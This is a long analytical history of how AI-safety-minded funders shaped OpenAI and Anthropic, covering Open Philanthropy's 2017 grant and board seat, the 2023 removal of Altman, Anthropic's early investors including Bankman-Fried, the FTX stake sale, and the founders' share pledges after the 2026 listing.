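Open Philanthropy's description of OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with itself is more doubtful, because that is hard to assess from outside. Karnofsky was assessing the employers of two housemates, one of them his future brother-in-law, and presumably learned a good deal about OpenAI at home. Friends on the inside can be excellent sources, but these two had chosen to work there and had reasons to think well of it. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the write-up before publication, so it was not an arm's-length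 assessment.

The field was so small that anyone qualified to advise Open Philanthropy on the grant probably knew the people who would receive it. Still, a funder from the safety community, advised by members of that community who worked at OpenAI, paid OpenAI to take the community's concerns more seriously, so OpenAI's later interest in safety is not an independent judgment of those concerns.

### Eight times MIRI's grant

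When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it had given MIRI $500,000, a sixtieth of the OpenAI grant. Later in 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of the OpenAI grant.

Open Philanthropy applied different tests to OpenAI and MIRI. It had strong reservations about MIRI's research, and in 2016 it limited its grant to MIRI partly because a larger one might signal a stronger endorsement than it intended. It increased the amount after a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation among machine learning researchers, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as enthusiastic. For MIRI, it was looking for something close to external validation, and it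 gave the review significant weight, though it stayed sceptical of MIRI's research overall.

Open Philanthropy cited no comparable review of OpenAI's safety research. It was betting on OpenAI's future importance and on Karnofsky's influence, so the eight-to-one ratio between the two sums does not mean it thought OpenAI's safety work was eight times better.

The grant was also large for OpenAI. If Good Ventures, the foundation that paid it, delivered all three instalments, the $30 million was 22 percent of the roughly $135 million in donations that OpenAI (2024) reported, and about a third of the money that did not come from Musk. TechStory gives a total of $133.2 million through 2021, based on the nonprofit's tax filings, which would make the share 22.5 percent.

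The money came when OpenAI needed it. Musk withheld his donations in late 2017, during the argument over who would control a for-profit OpenAI, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations. Altman testified at the 2026 trial that OpenAI had been running "on a shoestring", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. If Good Ventures paid its $10 million that year on schedule, it supplied about a fifth of the total. Alameda Research, the trading firm of the prominent effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, was another of the main donors in 2018.

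### What the low price seemed to show

That April, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) questioned what OpenAI was getting from the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. The $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. If that was too little to matter to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have been getting something other than money, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. He called the exchange "mutual validation".

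Readers objected in the comments. One argued that OpenAI had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it had little need for anyone's endorsement. This reader suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to give him the board seat for free, and charged only so that it could refuse others. Another noted that OpenAI might not yet have received the money pledged to it, so $30 million could be a significant share of its actual cash.

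The donation totals show that the second reader was right. The price was not low, so Hoffman's inference from a low price fails. But he had already argued that if the money did matter to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was substantially scaling up an organisation that he believed increased the risk from AI, which conflicted with the aim of reducing that risk.

He also made a prediction that does not depend on the price. He was less worried about people who already knew the field than about someone a year later who wanted to know where to put money or effort. That person would see Open Philanthropy funding OpenAI as part of its AI safety work, along with MIRI and the other safety groups, hear no public criticism, and take this for a consensus. A newcomer might mistake one funder's opinion for several endorsements. Given what Open Philanthropy had written about legitimacy, it would probably have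 agreed that newcomers would notice the grant, and hoped that they would.

### Did the grant speed up the race?

Hoffman's larger complaint was about OpenAI itself. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, also from April 2017, he argued that the laboratory did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence. If it did, the presence of a credible rival would push DeepMind to hurry. A laboratory with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work, but one that fears a less careful competitor may skip steps, which may lead the competitor to do the same. Publishing results would bring in still more competitors. If OpenAI's research did not lead towards superintelligence, it would draw money, talent and attention away from groups working on the real problem, and take up some of Karnofsky's time.

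He knew the people he was criticising. Christiano was a former housemate, whom he called one of the most careful and insightful AI safety thinkers he knew of. But he could not see how serious safety work and a race for capability made sense together in one organisation. He had talked to many people in the AI risk community, and none would defend OpenAI's original conception as their own opinion.

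Several commenters defended the company, or at least disputed his account of the race. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed, so DeepMind had never been alone in the race. Andrew Schreiber thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had done far more than OpenAI to start a race by beating the Korean champion Lee Sedol, because governments and scientists across Asia had been watching. Another commenter argued that people who ignored MIRI would listen to the same ideas from a laboratory doing excellent research, which was also Open Philanthropy's argument about legitimacy.

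Hoffman thought OpenAI's work probably had little to do with superintelligence. He was wrong about that, so the half of his argument about racing, which he considered less probable, still matters. The commenters were right that other laboratories would have competed anyway. But the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made Google and others hurry as he had described.

Whether the grant contributed depends on what OpenAI would have done without the money. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for it, reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky before answering critics on the EA Forum. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is right, since it had already been running for over a year. He thought that with less cash, OpenAI would most likely have held its next round of fundraising and created its for-profit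 company earlier than 2019, when both happened. He also thought the original donors might have given more. He hoped that the grant had slowed things down and was "quite skeptical of the view that we added to it".

Of Moskovitz's two possibilities, the trial evidence makes an earlier for-profit company look much more plausible than larger gifts from other donors. OpenAI missed its 2018 target by half even with Good Ventures among the donors, and its biggest donor had stopped giving. The founders had also already decided in 2017 that a nonprofit could not raise enough. If the grant did delay the for-profit company, it gave OpenAI some extra time as a nonprofit, which few of its critics would regard as a harm.

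A laboratory that seeks money early and in a hurry usually raises less or gives up more in return. Each experiment that OpenAI could afford in 2017 and 2018 also improved its chance of a striking result to show investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and the $30 million grant was under 3 percent of what OpenAI had raised by the end of that year, but early money can have more effect than its share suggests. The grant probably accelerated OpenAI a little or not at all, and nobody can measure an effect that small against the size of the later race.

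The grant may have mattered more for its influence on who joined OpenAI than for its money. Some critics within effective altruism have argued that it served as an advertisement, encouraging members of the movement to take jobs at OpenAI, including jobs unrelated to safety. This is plausible, because Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to improve careers in the field, but many of these people would have joined OpenAI anyway.

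### The seat after the money ran out

Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, was an OpenAI director for about four and a half years, and the grant covered three. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. After Musk left in February 2018, the board briefly had only four directors (Karnofsky, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever), which gave Karnofsky a quarter of the votes. By March 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit company, the board had grown to eight.

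The most serious safety dispute of those years went against Karnofsky's friends, even though he was on the board. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a New York Times report that in 2021 the senior scientist who left to form Anthropic, evidently Dario Amodei, went to the board with other researchers and tried to have Altman pushed out. They failed and then left the company. Amodei is Karnofsky's brother-in-law, so Karnofsky may well have felt that he could not take part, but it is not clear what he did.

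He left the board that autumn, citing a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. He joined the company himself in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Open Philanthropy had disclosed their engagement in 2017. The relationship had seemed to be an advantage, a sign that the two organisations would communicate easily, until Daniela and her brother became OpenAI's competitors.

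OpenAI (2021) announced Helen Toner's appointment to its board on 8 September 2021. She directed strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had earlier advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at Open Philanthropy. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take his seat. A reader replied that the arrangement had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could at most have recommended her, which seems the safer reading. Toner and another OpenAI director, Tasha McCauley, also sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that had received most of its money from Open Philanthropy.

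In the first seven months of 2023 three directors resigned: Reid Hoffman, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements, so the board shrank from nine members to six. Two of the six, Toner and McCauley, had links to Open Philanthropy. The AI safety community's share of the votes had therefore grown, although it had gained no seats.

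### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as its chairman. It said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four remaining directors were Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

Sutskever supplied much of the evidence. In testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo, most likely at D'Angelo's request. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss him. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he did not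 check her claims with the other people involved.

At least one of the complaints was about safety. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. If she is right, the directors had a good reason to act regardless of anyone's views on superintelligence, because a company's board should care if its chief executive misleads colleagues about a safety review.

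OpenAI's lawyer suggested another explanation. She asked Sutskever about a chain of connections from Toner to Anthropic, which ran through Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky, his wife Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario. She also asked about an article Toner published in October 2023. Sutskever remembered that it praised Anthropic, and he thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and had supported it at one point.

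Each link in the lawyer's chain is real, but the chain shows only that Toner knew people who knew Anthropic's founders. It does not explain D'Angelo's role, or why Sutskever, who came from mainstream AI research and had just been willing to see Toner go, wrote the memo. Toner and McCauley had only two of the six votes, so they could not have removed Altman on their own.

What happened after the dismissal gives the lawyer's story a little more support. Sutskever testified that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic, and that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about it (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). The merger would probably have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies. According to Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever said Toner suggested it, and she publicly disputed his account. The talks soon collapsed over practical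 obstacles. Having just dismissed their chief executive, the directors might well have turned to a rival whose founders knew OpenAI from working there, even without a prior plan.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that it would be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure this was not such a case. OpenAI's charitable mission allowed a director to think this way, since its directors owed their duty to humanity and not to shareholders, but it was a very hard thing to say to employees who were about to lose their jobs and shares.

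More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). By 20 November, Sutskever had said that he "deeply regrets" his part in Altman's removal and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

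Two years later, Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. More experienced directors might have produced a different outcome. But the board seat Open Philanthropy had badly wanted gave its holder only a vote, and by 2023 the employees and Microsoft could move the laboratory's work elsewhere if they disliked the result.

### Open Philanthropy's own questions

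Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more deeply at the end of the three years, and it published the questions it would ask. One was whether OpenAI still looked like one of the few leading groups, which it clearly did. The best part of Open Philanthropy's reasoning was its forecast that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, which many investors would not have predicted in 2017.

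It also asked whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or changes in its own thinking. There is little public evidence on this. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had been "holding space" for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He was unsure what he could legally share, and he added that it is hard to establish what any one director changes. OpenAI did serious alignment research in these years, but Amodei and Christiano were already on its staff before the grant, so Karnofsky can't be credited with bringing them there. He may have protected their work or helped it grow, but nobody outside the boardroom can tell.

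A third question was how well Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agreed about the risks from advanced AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected that some disagreements might appear, and they did. By the end of 2021 several of the people it trusted most at OpenAI had left to start a competitor. Two years later, the directors closest to it dismissed the chief executive, who was soon reinstated.

Renewal would have depended on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing the risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. Karnofsky gave Patel his own answer in January 2023, ten months before the crisis. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place.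 A stray "don't" in the transcript garbles his verdict on the grant, but he apparently meant that it was one of Open Philanthropy's better grants, "not one of the worse ones". He was judging his own decision, and his wife was by then president of a rival company, so he had reasons to be biased in either direction.

Karnofsky's defence depends on which company would have led the field without OpenAI. If it would have been a less careful one, a seat on OpenAI's board was worth having even if the grant sped up AI development somewhat. But the grant helped the wrong side if, as Hoffman supposed, DeepMind would have kept its lead and moved slowly. The commenters who listed the other laboratories in 2017 made the stronger argument, which somewhat favours Karnofsky.

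In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, appointed Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. He came from the US government's AI testing centre, and his seat was not tied to a $30 million grant, as Open Philanthropy's had been in 2017.

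## Anthropic's founders and first investors

Anthropic's founders and first investors had closer ties to the AI safety community than DeepMind's or OpenAI's did. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company at the beginning of 2021. One of them, Daniela Amodei, was the partner of Holden Karnofsky, who was still on OpenAI's board. Her brother Dario, who became chief executive, had been one of Karnofsky's technical advisors. Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing donor to MIRI, led the first funding round, and most of the money in the first two rounds came from one prominent effective altruist.

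### Why the group left OpenAI

Most accounts attribute the split from OpenAI to concerns about safety. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, a spring 2023 profile of Tallinn, cites people familiar with the matter who said that Dario Amodei and others left partly because they did not think OpenAI was focused enough on AI safety. According to The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026), Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research at the time, left amid disagreements over how to develop AI safely. Neither account explains the disagreements, and Semafor's sources may well have been friends of the founders.

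The founders at first said little in public about leaving OpenAI. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round that May, it did not mention OpenAI. Amodei said the company's goal was research that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them in ways that benefit people. He expected to focus on research "in the immediate term", which left room for products later. Someone who had left OpenAI because AI was advancing too fast would not have described a new company this way. The founders evidently accepted that advanced AI was coming and wanted to help build it.

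The founders' earlier work also combined safety research with making models more capable. The announcement listed previous research by members of the team, including alignment research such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the work on learning from human preferences that led to preference training. It also listed GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and the scaling laws, which describe how predictably such models improve as they grow. Semafor credits Amodei with pushing forward the language models that eventually became ChatGPT. The people who thought OpenAI was too careless about safety had therefore done much to put it in the lead.

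There was also a struggle over who should run OpenAI. The New York Times dated the failed attempt to have Altman pushed out to 2021, but it probably came somewhat earlier, since Anthropic was founded at the beginning of that year. If the report is right in substance, the group might have stayed at OpenAI under another chief executive, which suggests they distrusted Altman at least as much as they disliked any particular research policy. Safety concerns could still explain why they left, since people who think a technology could be catastrophic have good reason to care whether they trust the person in charge of it.

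Money explains the founding of Anthropic in 2021 less well than the founders' present fortunes suggest. The company had no product and did not expect one soon, and anyone who only wanted to get rich could have stayed at OpenAI, which had Microsoft's money and a language model to sell. Ambition is a more plausible motive than greed. The founders knew how to build the most powerful models of the time, and may have wanted to do so without answering to Altman.

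Critics also point to what Anthropic has become. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, concluded that the company's filing for its share sale plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thought Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to improve AI, which the company says it must do or lose to its rivals. The filing is poor evidence of what the founders wanted at the start, because a company about to sell shares has good reason to sound normal and five years of competition can change an organisation a great deal.

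Conduct that put the company at a disadvantage is better evidence. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. The delay gave OpenAI's ChatGPT a long head start with the public. Tallinn owned shares in Anthropic, so he had a reason to defend it, but he criticised the company freely in the same interview.

Dario Amodei is the founder with the best-documented ties to the safety community. Besides advising Open Philanthropy, he had pledged part of his income through Giving What We Can, according to InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026). In 2023 he told the New York Times podcast Hard Fork that he shared some of effective altruism's ideas but objected to sorting people into tribes, and he says he does not consider himself an effective altruist. By then the movement's most famous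 donor faced trial for fraud, so the label had become a burden. His pledge and his work for Open Philanthropy came earlier, and they are the relevant evidence of a tie at Anthropic's founding.

### Tallinn, Moskovitz and the first $124 million

Tallinn at first doubted that AI was dangerous, but changed his mind after a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport in March 2009. In November 2020, six months before Anthropic's first funding round, Kahn wrote in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020) that Tallinn had arguably done more than any other technology investor to address the threat from AI. This judgement is useful because Kahn made it before Anthropic existed and could influence it.

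Tallinn, Anthropic's first lead investor, met Dario Amodei through MIRI, a safety nonprofit, much as DeepMind's founders had reached Thiel through the Singularity Summit. While Amodei was at OpenAI, Tallinn regularly met him and others there and offered to pay for safety research, though he never put money into OpenAI. According to Semafor, Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), which retells a Forbes article, Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. Both accounts could be true.

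Dustin Moskovitz's tie to the AI safety community is just as clear, since his fortune had paid for Open Philanthropy's grants. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) describes him and Tallinn as well-known investors in effective altruist circles.

Anthropic named three other investors in the round. Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google. James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested in 2021 and again in the second round. The center's name suggests an interest in the same dangers, but that is weak evidence. The announcement gives no reasons why any of the three invested beyond Amodei's remark that the investors "support us in this mission", which founders tend to say about their investors. This is too little evidence to count them either as members of the safety community or as outsiders persuaded by its arguments.

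Schmidt would be the most interesting of the first investors if he had no earlier tie to the AI safety community. Even then, his investment would mainly be evidence that he expected Anthropic to do well. Someone can invest in an AI company because its founders built GPT-3 without ever thinking about AI escaping human control.

Anthropic did not publish how much each investor put in, so the safety community's exact share of the $124 million is unknown. The investments by Tallinn and Moskovitz establish founding ties regardless of their size.

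Tallinn did not join the board. He argued instead for appointing Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy, because he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Open Philanthropy had taken a similar approach at OpenAI four years earlier.

### Bankman-Fried's $500 million

Sam Bankman-Fried put far more money into Anthropic than anyone else in its first two years. He had founded the trading firm Alameda Research and FTX, which became one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. According to Huxiu, he invested $500 million through Alameda in October 2021, which gave him about 13.5 percent of Anthropic. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) gives Anthropic's value at the time as $3.4 billion, which is roughly consistent with that stake.

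Sam Bankman-Fried provided most of the $580 million second round that Anthropic announced in 2022, when the company had around 40 people and had not released Claude. He supplied 71 percent of the $704 million raised in the first two rounds.

According to a New York Times report summarised in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026), Bankman-Fried was a well-known effective altruist who shared Amodei's concern about the risks of powerful AI. They moved in the same circles, and mutual acquaintances put them in touch shortly after Amodei left OpenAI. Alameda had already given money to OpenAI. It makes more sense to treat Anthropic's first two funding rounds as one founding period, because counting only the first would leave out Bankman-Fried, who invested in the second and paid for most of the company's early research.

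Bankman-Fried's motives are harder to judge than Tallinn's. When he invested in Anthropic, he was also illegally using his customers' money for many other bets and giving heavily to politicians to gain influence. With so many other uses for the money, he probably thought less about the Anthropic investment than its size suggests. He also stood to make a fortune if the company succeeded, because he took shares in it, which Open Philanthropy had not done at OpenAI.

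Two more investors in the round worked for Bankman-Fried: Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Nishad Singh, a senior engineer at FTX. Whatever they believed about AI, they were hardly in a position to judge the investment independently, so their participation adds little to his. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research all invested again.

### The sale of FTX's shares

FTX collapsed in November 2022, after a run on deposits exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customer accounts. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Anthropic had already received his money and kept the cash that was funding its research. The administrators of the bankrupt exchange took over the stake and sold it in 2024 to raise money for customers.

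FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic stake in two parts, both at about $30 a share. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reported that 24 buyers took 29.5 million shares in the first sale, in March 2024. ATIC Third International Investment, from Abu Dhabi, paid $500 million for 16.6 million of them. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, spent $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity spent $50 million. FTX reportedly refused to sell to Saudi investors. A court filing of 31 May described the second sale, in which the remaining 15 million shares went for $452.2 million, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024). The largest buyer was G Squared, a venture capital fund, which paid $135 million.

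The two sales brought in about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried had paid. The Block's list of buyers shows that Grigera Naón is wrong to credit Jane Street with the whole purchase, and her own article also names the Ford Foundation as a buyer.

Some creditors objected that the shares should have benefited FTX's customers directly. Bankman-Fried has also complained about the sale, which in hindsight was very badly timed. Using the price range that Anthropic proposed before it listed, Huxiu estimated that the shares would have been worth more than $30 billion, almost four times the shortfall in FTX's accounts. But it's hard to blame the administrators, because their job was to repay people who had lost their savings, and holding a startup's shares for two more years would have meant risking customers' money again.

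(The $30 that the administrators received cannot be compared directly with the $83 at which Anthropic's shares went on sale in 2026. Bankman-Fried had bought 44.5 million shares, and Huxiu's estimate only works if each of them had since become about ten.)

The sale also moved a large part of Anthropic out of the safety community's hands, so the company's early funders are not a reliable guide to its later owners. By the summer of 2024, an Abu Dhabi investment company, a trading firm, mutual funds and more than twenty venture capital funds held shares that an effective altruist had bought three years earlier. Nothing suggests that these buyers took part in the bankruptcy sale because they were worried about AI.

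### How later money dwarfed the first rounds

Before it listed in November 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. The first two rounds made up 0.5% of that. The shift to larger investors began with Google, which had invested $300 million by early 2023, and sped up from 2025, when large venture capital firms arrived. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the sums for several of these firms and for the public share sale. The largest private round, in May 2026, valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Forbes, *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each*). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives a figure for Amazon, but it is less reliable because Augment is a share-trading firm and part of Amazon's commitment depends on conditions.

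| Date | Main investors | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $124 million | Anthropic |
| Announced 2022 | Bankman-Fried and others | $580 million | Anthropic |
| By early 2023 | Google | $300 million | Semafor |
| March 2025 | Lightspeed and others | $3.5 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Since 2025 | Iconiq | More than $6 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| By 2026 | Amazon | Up to $33 billion | Augment |
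| May 2026 | Private round | $65 billion | Forbes |
| November 2026 | Public share sale | About $93.5 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

Some of these rows may overlap because a firm such as Iconiq can invest through a larger round, so adding them up could count the same money twice. The last row also includes shares that existing holders sold, including about $280 million worth from each founder.

When a company issues new shares, its earlier investors keep the same number of shares but own a smaller fraction of the company. FTX's stake in Anthropic, for example, began at about 13.5 percent and had shrunk to 7.84 percent by 2024, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The same shares would have been about 3.4 percent of Anthropic at the end of its first day of trading, based on the $1.27 trillion market value given in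 Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026).

Journalists often forget that later funding rounds dilute an early investor's stake. EconoTimes' headline figure of $117.6 billion applies the percentage FTX held in 2024 to a valuation from 2026, as the article acknowledges, and so overstates the lost stake roughly threefold. Axios expected in February 2024 that FTX's shares could sell for well over $2 billion, apparently because it scaled up the original investment in line with Anthropic's valuation. The administrators got about two-thirds of that.

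### What the first rounds bought

Anthropic's early investors paid far less for their ownership than later ones did. Bankman-Fried paid about $37 million for each percent of the company. One percent would have cost $615 million at the March 2025 valuation and $9.65 billion by May 2026. Iconiq has invested more than ten times as much as he did, and its stake at listing was worth more than $26 billion, or about 2 percent of the company.

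The first investors could also influence what kind of company Anthropic would be, while later ones mostly had to accept the company as it was. Tallinn could argue over who should sit on a small board. By 2026, anyone who bought shares was buying into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and a special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes. The founders may have wanted most of this anyway, but investors with other priorities could have demanded an ordinary company in 2021, when they had more bargaining power than Anthropic.

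In 2022 Anthropic had 40 people and no customers. It had to train large models, which requires expensive computing, before it could have a product to show Google or a venture capital firm. The early money paid for that work. Later investors gave Anthropic hundreds of times as much, but by then the models already existed.

Anthropic probably could have raised its first round without the safety community's money, since its founders had worked on the most impressive language model in the world and Schmidt was willing to invest. The second round is more doubtful. Few people in 2021 would have put half a billion dollars into a laboratory of that size with nothing to sell, and Google invested its $300 million only after ChatGPT had made technology companies want their own language models. Without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would probably have trained smaller models or sold part of itself to a large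 technology company a year or two sooner.

By 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, and he described his philosophy as "I want to displace money that doesn't care." This defence of his investments works only if the companies would have raised the money anyway. If a careless investor would have funded the same company on the same scale, a careful one who takes his place gains some influence and does no harm. If nobody else would have funded it, the careful investor has added a competitor to a race he thinks is dangerous. Tallinn saw this problem at the time, saying it was great to have a laboratory with a focus on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation".

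The displacement argument is stronger for the first round than for the second, and the effect doesn't last in either case. A careful investor can fill a $124 million round, but nobody in the safety community could have filled a $65 billion one, so Anthropic's later growth depended on investors who had never shared Tallinn's reasons for investing. Once Anthropic had taken their money, he could do little more to slow the company down than any other small shareholder.

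### The stakes at listing, and Tallinn's change of mind

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 the next day, closed at $97.17, and fell to about $85 the day after. Forbes put Tallinn's stake at $18.3 billion. That is between 1 and 2 percent of the company, depending on the share price used, and a little less than each of the seven founders owned. The founders held about $20 billion each and have promised 80 percent of it to philanthropy.

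Amazon and Google, which had no part in the founding, had the largest holdings. Their stakes were worth about $316 billion together, more than twice as much as those of all seven founders. Cameron values employees' shares and options at nearly $250 billion at the listing price. He cites a Hill.com estimate that about 600 early employees each held more than $100 million. Bankman-Fried, who was in prison, held nothing, but his shares would have been worth about $43 billion at the end of the first day if the administrators had kept them.

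Tallinn's large stake gives him an obvious reason to speak well of Anthropic, and he told Semafor that it was "way more safety conscious" than any other laboratory he had seen. But in the same interview he called his own strategy a failure. Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded had not signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained of a "dissonance" between being privately concerned and publicly avoiding any steps to address the concern. He wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train any new model, and he was no longer sure that anybody should be building such systems.

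In December 2026, less than three weeks after the listing, Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people fail to keep AI under their control. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* that he wants a halt to the training of new models because AI is now helping to build more AI.

The BBC noted that critics often see such warnings as hype, or as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead. Tallinn's proposal could raise the second suspicion, because he would let companies keep selling their current models during a moratorium, and Anthropic has some of the best. But a halt would very probably cost Tallinn billions. Investors value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars because they expect it to keep improving, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not. Tallinn even welcomed it as a step in the right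 direction when the Trump administration decided to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

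## How company shares now pay for AI safety work

For about a decade, money moved mostly from people who worried about AI to the companies building it. Open Philanthropy gave a grant to OpenAI, and Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried provided much of Anthropic's early funding. Now money has started to come back. Anthropic's founders, staff and early backers hold shares worth far more than the AI safety community has ever had available to spend, and they have promised a large part of them to charity. Some of this will reach organisations that study the risks of AI, including a few that inspect Anthropic and its rivals. Those inspectors, or at least their funders, may have a reason to want Anthropic's share price to stay high.

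### How the shares reach charities

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, well before the company listed, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman said they did this so they would not profit personally from selling the stock, which is now worth billions of dollars. He declined to name the nonprofit.

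Donors normally can't take back shares they give to a nonprofit, but they often keep a say in how it spends the gift, for example by sitting on the board of a family foundation. While the recipient is secret, outsiders can't tell who decides on its grants or whether any will go to AI safety groups. The couple can no longer get richer from Anthropic's success, but it may let them give more away, and people who intend to give away most of their fortune may care about that almost as much.

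The founders' pledge is much larger and much less firm. All seven founders promise 80 percent of their personal stakes to philanthropy. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, and Anthropic repeated it in the filing for its share sale. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes the pledges in the filing as voluntary and revocable, and that their timing and recipients are still uncertain.

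The founders' holdings are nearly identical, at about 240 million shares each, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, worked out from the filing. At the listing price of $83, the pledge comes to

7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8 ≈ $112 billion.

That is about 900 times the $124 million that Anthropic raised in its first round. Every $10 on the share price moves the pledge by about $13 billion. At the $58.90 that investors paid in the last private round, it was worth about $79 billion. On paper it lost some $16 billion on the second day of trading alone. (These sums are very slightly too high, because about 1 percent of each founder's count consists of options, which cost something to exercise, and shares that are just about to vest.)

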